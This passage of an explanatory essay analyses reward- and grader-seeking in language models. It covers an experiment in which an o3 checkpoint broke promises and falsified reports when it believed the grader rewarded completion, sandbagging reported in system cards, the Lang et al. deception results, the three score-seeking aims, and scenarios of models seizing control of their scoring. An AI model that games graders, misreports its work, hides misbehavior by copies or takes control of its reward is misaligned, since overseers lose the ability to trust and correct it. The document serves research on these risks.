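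The copies then got a coding task that required a restricted tool. To get access to the tool, each copy had to promise a supervisor never to use it. The copy could then complete the task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap |
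|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

So the late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed its grader rewarded. In one transcript, the model recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a serious failure. It then reasoned that the grader runs unit tests and that keeping its promise would make them fail, so it decided to make the promise and break it. The researchers chose this transcript as a clear example, so most may be less explicit. They found the same pattern on a second task, in which the model could avoid bad consequences only by falsifying regulatory reports. The gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

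The documents did not cause the 87% rate of broken promises, because the late checkpoint already broke its promise about that often before it saw any documents. Believing that the grader rewards completion barely changed its behavior, while believing that the grader rewards honesty made it keep its promise 91% of the time. In the second case, the documents also stated that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task done, so the model was honest against its developer's supposed wishes.

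The documents also affected behavior in ways unrelated to the grader. Both copies of the early checkpoint broke their promises much less often than the original did. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made both copies more honest, regardless of who was described as wanting it. Each copy's rate is therefore a poor estimate of how the original model behaves, and the difference between the two copies is more informative.

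### Other explanations for the increase

The late checkpoint might have a larger gap because it is better at using the documents. Among the fifth of answers with the longest reasoning, pooled across ten of the coding evaluations, the late checkpoint mentioned the documents' claims in its reasoning 11% of the time, compared with about 1% for the early checkpoint.

To control for this, the researchers repeated the comparison using only answers in which the model correctly recalled an authority's preference. The average gap still grew for all three rivals. But the filter removed at least 98.9% of the early checkpoint's answers on each of those ten evaluations, and all of them on several, so the control rests on few examples.

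Longer reasoning didn't account for the increase either, since it also appeared among answers of similar length. Nor did the later checkpoint seem to find the documents about the grader more believable than the others. When the researchers asked the models to rate how realistic the documents were, the late checkpoint gave slightly lower ratings for every authority. (A model's stated rating may differ from how far the documents changed its beliefs, so this is weak evidence.)

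Another possibility is that a better programmer thinks more about software, and that graders are more closely associated with software than users or executives are. Replacing the rival with Python's official style guide, which is even more closely tied to programming, would be a good check. Højmark and colleagues haven't run this experiment, but they note that the gap also grew in many of the scenarios that combined coding with a moral conflict.

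Chance probably doesn't explain the largest differences. Most of the rates come from a single round of training on the documents, but when the researchers repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the results stayed within 6 points of one another. The true variation is probably larger, because the repeats used an earlier recipe and largely the same documents. Still, it would have to be many times larger to produce a gap of 78 points.

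The evidence for growth comes from one training run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. The method also compares only the authorities the researchers chose. A model that sides with the grader over users might give even more weight to something the researchers left out, such as OpenAI's published rules for model behavior.

Planting beliefs may also stop working on more capable models. A model that recognizes that someone has planted a belief could treat the experiment as a test, as current models do with statements in a prompt. The researchers searched their transcripts for such doubts and found no clear cases.

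### Why stated reasoning is weak evidence

A model can act on a belief about the grader without writing it down, so checking its reasoning for mentions of the grader is much easier but can miss such cases. Højmark and colleagues also ran tests that stated the grader's preference in the prompt. Two o3 checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took an action aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Even if every transcript with such reasoning also contained such an action, at least 7% of transcripts would contain the action without the reasoning.

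A model may also speculate about its grader at length and then do what it would have done anyway, as the earlier work on metagaming found. Counting such passages can therefore underestimate or overestimate reward-seeking.

Actions aimed at the grader are somewhat better evidence. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, some o3 checkpoints searched for the grading script and read it in up to a third of samples. METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden test suite. But a programmer who wants to satisfy a user may also read the tests to learn what the task requires, so reading a grader isn't enough to identify the policy.

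Anthropic has looked for signs of grader awareness inside its models and described the results in their 2026 system cards. In one case from the April card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model had gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning explicitly that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The May card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that early training snapshots speculated about what a grader would probably check and adapted their work to it.

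For Opus 4.8, Anthropic also used a monitor that reads the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing text. According to Højmark and colleagues, the monitor detected grader awareness in about 5% of a sample of training episodes. In these episodes, neither the prompt nor the model's writing mentioned grading, so someone reading only the transcript would have missed the awareness.

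For the June card on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic also intervened on the internal signs it found. It trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a particular concept in the activations. The probes showed that Fable 5 represented easy-to-exploit environments differently from hard-to-exploit ones, and that the distinction grew during training. Researchers then steered the model by shifting its activations in the direction opposite to grader awareness. Its behavior changed and its reward fell, which is evidence that the representation was affecting what the model did.

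Most of this awareness seemed to be a passive belief that somebody would grade the work, but in some cases the model appeared to act deliberately to satisfy the grader. Steering mainly reduced habits of style and presentation that graders seemed to reward, and Anthropic saw no serious increase in misaligned behavior. So a model's representation of its grader can influence its work while visibly changing little more than the formatting.

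These measurements differ from the grader gap because a model could be aware of its grader in every episode and still have a gap of zero.

### A large gap behind ordinary outputs

The grader gap measures how a model responds when satisfying the grader conflicts with satisfying another authority. How often the model behaves differently from an intent-following policy in ordinary use also depends on how often such conflicts arise.

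In the earlier worked example, the evaluator-model policy could gain by departing from the task-giver's intent on about 2.5% of tasks. Suppose a model's choices on those tasks depend on its beliefs about the grader as strongly as the late o3 checkpoint's promises did, with a gap of 78 points. Those beliefs would then change its output on about 2% of all tasks. If the grader and the user never disagreed, the beliefs would change none of its outputs, but the gap would still be 78 points.

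Two policies can therefore have a large grader gap and still produce nearly the same outputs on tasks where the grader is nearly always right. Because of this gap, knowing that a model follows its grader still tells us a good deal, namely how its behavior will change if its beliefs about the grader change. Those beliefs could change because a developer replaces the grader, part of a scoring rubric ends up in the prompt, or the model guesses wrong.

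The copy of the late o3 checkpoint that believed its grader rewards honesty broke its promise 9% of the time, so an evaluator who tested only that copy might have concluded that it was fairly honest. The other copy, which differed only in the documents it had learned from, broke the same promise 87% of the time. A model that recognizes an honesty test during a safety evaluation is in much the same position as the first copy, so its good score may depend on its belief that the test rewards honesty.

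## What changes when the model outgrows the grader or grading stops

The error rates reported so far mostly describe fixed collections of outputs. As a model improves, it writes things those collections didn't contain, and the grader may be much worse at judging them.

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how a grader's errors change with the strength of the model it grades. They had 15 language models answer questions in math, general knowledge and verbal reasoning, then had each model judge all the answers without seeing the correct ones. On math, Qwen2.5-72B's false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepted, was 32% for Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly weak model, and 83% for the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the graders showed the same pattern in all three subjects.

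The explanation seems to be that strong models' mistakes are harder to see. Weak models often contradict themselves, while a strong model may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so the solution reads like a correct one. When Zhou and colleagues had a separate language model look for surface-level errors, it found fewer in stronger models' work.

This weakens the incentive to be right. Suppose the grader accepts 95% of correct answers from both models. Youden's $J$ is then 0.63 for the weak model's answers and 0.12 for the strong model's. Raising the chance of a correct answer from 50% to 90% would increase the weak model's expected grade by 25 points but the strong model's by only 5. A confident tone that made a pass 6 points more likely would raise the strong model's expected grade more than that gain in correctness.

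On the other hand, a strong model makes fewer mistakes for the grader to miss. If the weak model is right half of the time, 16% of its answers are wrong and accepted. If the strong model is right 90% of the time, the figure is about 8%. So on a fixed set of tasks, the accepted work can get better even as the grader gets worse at judging it. But people give stronger models harder tasks. If the strong model is right on only half of those, and the grader still misses 83% of its errors, about 42% of everything it submits is wrong and accepted. (Zhou and colleagues found no consistent link between a question's difficulty and the share of wrong answers that graders caught, so carrying the 83% over is a reasonable guess.)

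Zhou and colleagues also used graders to filter out bad answers. When the answers came from strong models, using a better grader made little difference. GPT-4o improved accuracy by at most about 10 points, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B did nearly as well.

None of these models had trained against the graders, and the graders had no answer key. Gupta and Joshi consider it a hypothesis that graders with a key decline similarly. The evidence from training is mixed. In one study they review, a weak language-model judge scored medical answers against a checklist, and the share of newly credited items that didn't deserve credit rose from 39% to 65% during training. A strong judge showed no such trend. In Zhang's study of incomplete unit tests, false positives didn't become more common over 800 training steps.

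A model that believes its wrong answer will submit it whether it is following intent or predicting its grade, so these errors alone don't distinguish the two policies. The policies behave differently when the model knows something about its work that the grader can't see.

### Evaluators who see only part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this situation mathematically. In the paper's model, an evaluator sees a partial record of what an assistant did, such as a log file, forms a belief about what happened, and rates the work by its average quality under that belief. The predictable error $b$ is the amount by which the evaluator overestimates the work, and it is negative when the evaluator underestimates it.

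One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. In this illustration with invented numbers, a successful installation is worth 10, leaving the computer alone is worth 0, and a failed installation is worth −4 if the user sees the error and −6 if the assistant hides it. Installation works half the time. Attempting it with errors visible is therefore worth 3 on average, and attempting it with errors hidden is worth 2, so a policy that follows the user's intent attempts the installation and leaves errors visible.

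The evaluator sees a message when the installation works. A log with no message could mean that the assistant hid a failure or that it never tried. If the evaluator thinks these are equally likely, they rate such a log at −3. Hiding errors then gets an average rating of 3.5, while trying without hiding them gets 3. Hiding stops getting the higher average only when the evaluator is more than two-thirds sure that a missing message means a hidden failure. Lang and colleagues trained simulated policies on an example like this, and the behavior switched exactly where their theory predicted.

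More suspicion doesn't fully solve the problem. In the paper's second example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, so a suspicious evaluator underrates good work, and the assistant does better by printing a long log that the evaluator would rather not read. Scott Emmons, one of the paper's authors, compares this to his own childhood in the AXRP podcast interview *33 - RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. A child told to clean the house might sweep dirt under the couch, and might also carry the broom through the living room on every trip so that the parents watching television see it.

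Lang and colleagues prove that one of these two problems must occur whenever the policy that looks best isn't a policy that is best. The core of the argument is a subtraction. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy by intent and $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ the best by appearance, and suppose neither is also best by the other standard. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{obs}}}[T+b] > \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[T+b] \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{obs}}}[T] < \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[T]$$

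so the average of $b$ must be higher under $\pi_{\text{obs}}$. Either the evaluator overestimates the work by more, which the paper calls deceptive inflation, or they underestimate it by less. The paper calls the second outcome overjustification, because the policy gives up some real quality to make its good work visible.

The proof assumes that the same events always leave the same record and that training has unlimited comparisons. The problem would disappear if the evaluator knew exactly how the policy behaves and reasoned perfectly, because they would read a silent log correctly on average. Real evaluators can't do this, but developers can try to allow for what an evaluator couldn't see. In four small tests, standard training failed every time, and training with this correction found the best policy in three. The correction needs an accurate account of the evaluator's beliefs, and even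 with one, the ratings sometimes contain too little information to tell a safe goal from an unsafe one.

A policy doesn't need to represent its evaluator to deceive it. Emmons says the definition deliberately covers deception learned by trial and error, so hiding error messages could be a habit, like starting every answer with "Certainly". But a policy that predicts its evaluator can also work out what a new evaluator will miss.

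Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that this matters most for work that is hard to check, such as AI safety research. A model that tries only where somebody might look could produce research that looks impressive but has little substance. The essay predicts less damage to AI capabilities research, where an experiment soon shows whether performance improved. If so, we can't infer from a model's good record on checkable work that its other work is equally good.

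### When nobody is grading

An intent-following policy can work without a grader, because its estimate of what the task-giver wants doesn't depend on a score. It's less clear what a policy that models its evaluators would do, since every task in its training had a score to predict.

Once grading stops, the model might predict what a good grader would reward and do that. Its behavior would then be about as good as the predicted grader's standards, which could be very good. It might instead predict what the flawed grader from its training would reward and keep using the same tricks, although they no longer raise its score. If the model wants to score well only when it will actually receive a score, that motive gives it no reason to prefer good work to bad, and whatever other motives it has will determine its behavior.

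We can put these possibilities together. Let $q$ be the model's estimate of the chance that its output will receive a score, and let $m(x,y)$ be how much its other motives favor that output. The model picks the output that maximizes

$$q\left[\hat{T}(x,y)+b(x,y)\right]+m(x,y)$$

If the model has no other motives, $q$ affects its behavior only when it is exactly zero. A one-in-a-million chance of being graded is enough to keep it working as it did in training. If it has other motives, the size of $q$ matters. Suppose careful work raises the expected score by 0.3, and the model has a slight preference, worth 0.02, for a quick and careless answer. It works carefully as long as it thinks the chance of being graded is above about 7%. If its other motive is instead a wish to help the user, its behavior may improve when it thinks nobody is grading.

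Redwood Research makes a related distinction between models that always act as though they are in training, however strong the evidence against it, and models that give the score less weight as they become more confident that training is over. The first kind should earn more reward, because the second will sometimes give the score less weight while still in training. But training favors the first kind only weakly if it never makes a model as confident that training is over as real use does.

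Developers can also make the score irrelevant on purpose. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* suggests honestly telling the model that it will get the maximum score whatever it does. Like a constant bonus, a guaranteed score is the same for every output, so it doesn't affect which one the model chooses. The model's other motives, good or bad, then determine its choice. Alternatively, developers could describe a better way of grading the work. A model that follows its grader might adapt at once, without retraining. This would be a practical advantage, but only if the model believes the description, and it would probably stop believing a developer who lies about grading.

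According to another Redwood Research essay, outsiders might also offer a model rewards much later, or run many copies of it with different incentives. Developers control their own grader fairly tightly, but they can't stop outsiders from making such offers.

Models that learn to look good to a grader may keep doing so after grading stops. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributes much of current models' misbehavior to poor grading on hard-to-check tasks, and warns that similar behavior could carry over to real use. This attribution is an informed judgment, and it doesn't show whether the models imagine a grader or just repeat what used to work.

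### Three things a score-seeking model might want

So far "the score" has meant one thing, but several aims lead to the same behavior in ordinary training. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who helped develop the behavioral selection model, describes three.

A model might want reward on the current episode, like Carlsmith's reward-on-the-episode seeker. If developers reward a model separately for reviewing its own code, the review is a different episode from the writing, and the reviewer gains nothing by protecting the writer. A model might instead want each single action to be reinforced. It would then care about the rewards that follow the action, with later ones usually counting for less:

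$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount between 0 and 1. When the only reward comes at the end of an episode, as is standard for language models, this aim produces the same behavior as the first. The two aims differ if, say, an overseer's approval of step 9 affects only step 9, because a model that cares only about step 5 wouldn't help to earn that approval. The third aim is to be the model that developers choose to deploy, even if that sometimes means giving up reward.

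The table shows how an idealized model with each aim would probably act in three situations where they could differ.

| What the model wants | Grading stops | A credible offer of high reward for open misbehavior | Monitoring a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward on the episode | Acts as if still in training, or follows other motives | Accepts | Reports misbehavior to earn its own reward |
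| Reinforcement of the current action | Acts as if still in training, or follows other motives | Accepts if the reward follows this action | Reports misbehavior for the same reason |
| To be deployed | Works well while developers could replace it | Declines, to avoid being withdrawn | May stay silent, because a report could get both copies withdrawn |

The model that wants to be deployed looks best in the first two situations, and Mallen considers it one of the more dangerous. It behaves well only while developers can remove it. He also worries that developers could create such a model by accident, because if they keep training against models that openly grab reward, the ones that remain may be those that have learned to hide.

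Such an offer is a useful test only if the model believes it. A model that wants reward might decline because it suspects that the developers will interrupt the test and penalize it. Real models also probably have a mix of these aims, so few would fit neatly into one row.

### Taking control of the score

The largest possible false positive is control over the grading itself, as in the earlier case of a model that grades its own answers.

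Cotra argued that taking control becomes the model's best strategy once people can no longer understand or control what it is doing. In the lab, her imagined model Alex can't do much better than good work combined with some manipulation. After deployment, many copies of Alex transform science and technology, and people keep rewarding it according to whether things seem to be going well. Alex could earn those rewards by making real discoveries, but it could also alter records, threaten people, or edit the reward directly and stop anyone from changing it back. If the company caught an early attempt and penalized it, she expected Alex to become more patient.

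One reply is that the model may have no opportunity to take control. A model that seeks reward only within a short episode would have to take control before the episode ends, and one that seeks reward only for a single action would have to do it in one step. Instances of the model in different episodes could cooperate, but each would have to rely on another to share the reward.

Trying to take control may also not be worth the risk. Suppose honest work earns the maximum score of 1 with probability $s$, an attempt to take control earns it with probability $c$, and failure at either earns 0. For a model that cares only about the current episode, the attempt is worthwhile only if $c$ is greater than $s$. A model that succeeds honestly 95% of the time would need a better than 95% chance of taking control. Redwood Research similarly argues that many such models would take little to satisfy, because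 people can give them the score they want.

The same inequality shows where this reply fails. If the model solves a task only 10% of the time, a 20% chance of controlling the score is enough to make taking control attractive, so the danger is greatest on tasks where honest work usually fails. And if a model becomes capable enough for $c$ to approach 1, it does slightly better by taking control even on tasks it could almost always solve honestly. Redwood Research expects this to happen eventually, since force would become the most reliable way to guarantee even a modest goal. Cotra's version also doesn't assume a short episode, and a model that values future scores has much more to gain from taking control.

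A real incident suggests that models can be drawn to the scoring process. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, that summer seemed to be motivated mainly by how their evaluation would be scored.

### Which parts of the claim depend on the training tasks

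A model that learns about code to predict its grades keeps that knowledge when the tasks change or grading stops. This part of the claim doesn't depend on which grader is used.

When the model outgrows the grader or grading stops, the claim that the two policies behave almost identically may no longer hold. The limit on lost quality still holds for any graded task, but a developer has to measure the gap in predictable error on outputs that the current model can produce, because a measurement from a weaker model may be far too low. The earlier estimate that 119 tasks are enough to see the policies differ assumes that the tasks come from the same source as those the model will be given in use, and that the checker can see what the grader missed. Neither assumption is safe for a stronger model on harder work.

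When grading stops, no grader error rate limits how much a policy that models its evaluators can differ from one that follows their intent. The model's behavior then depends on whether it imagines a grader, expects one to return, or has other motives.
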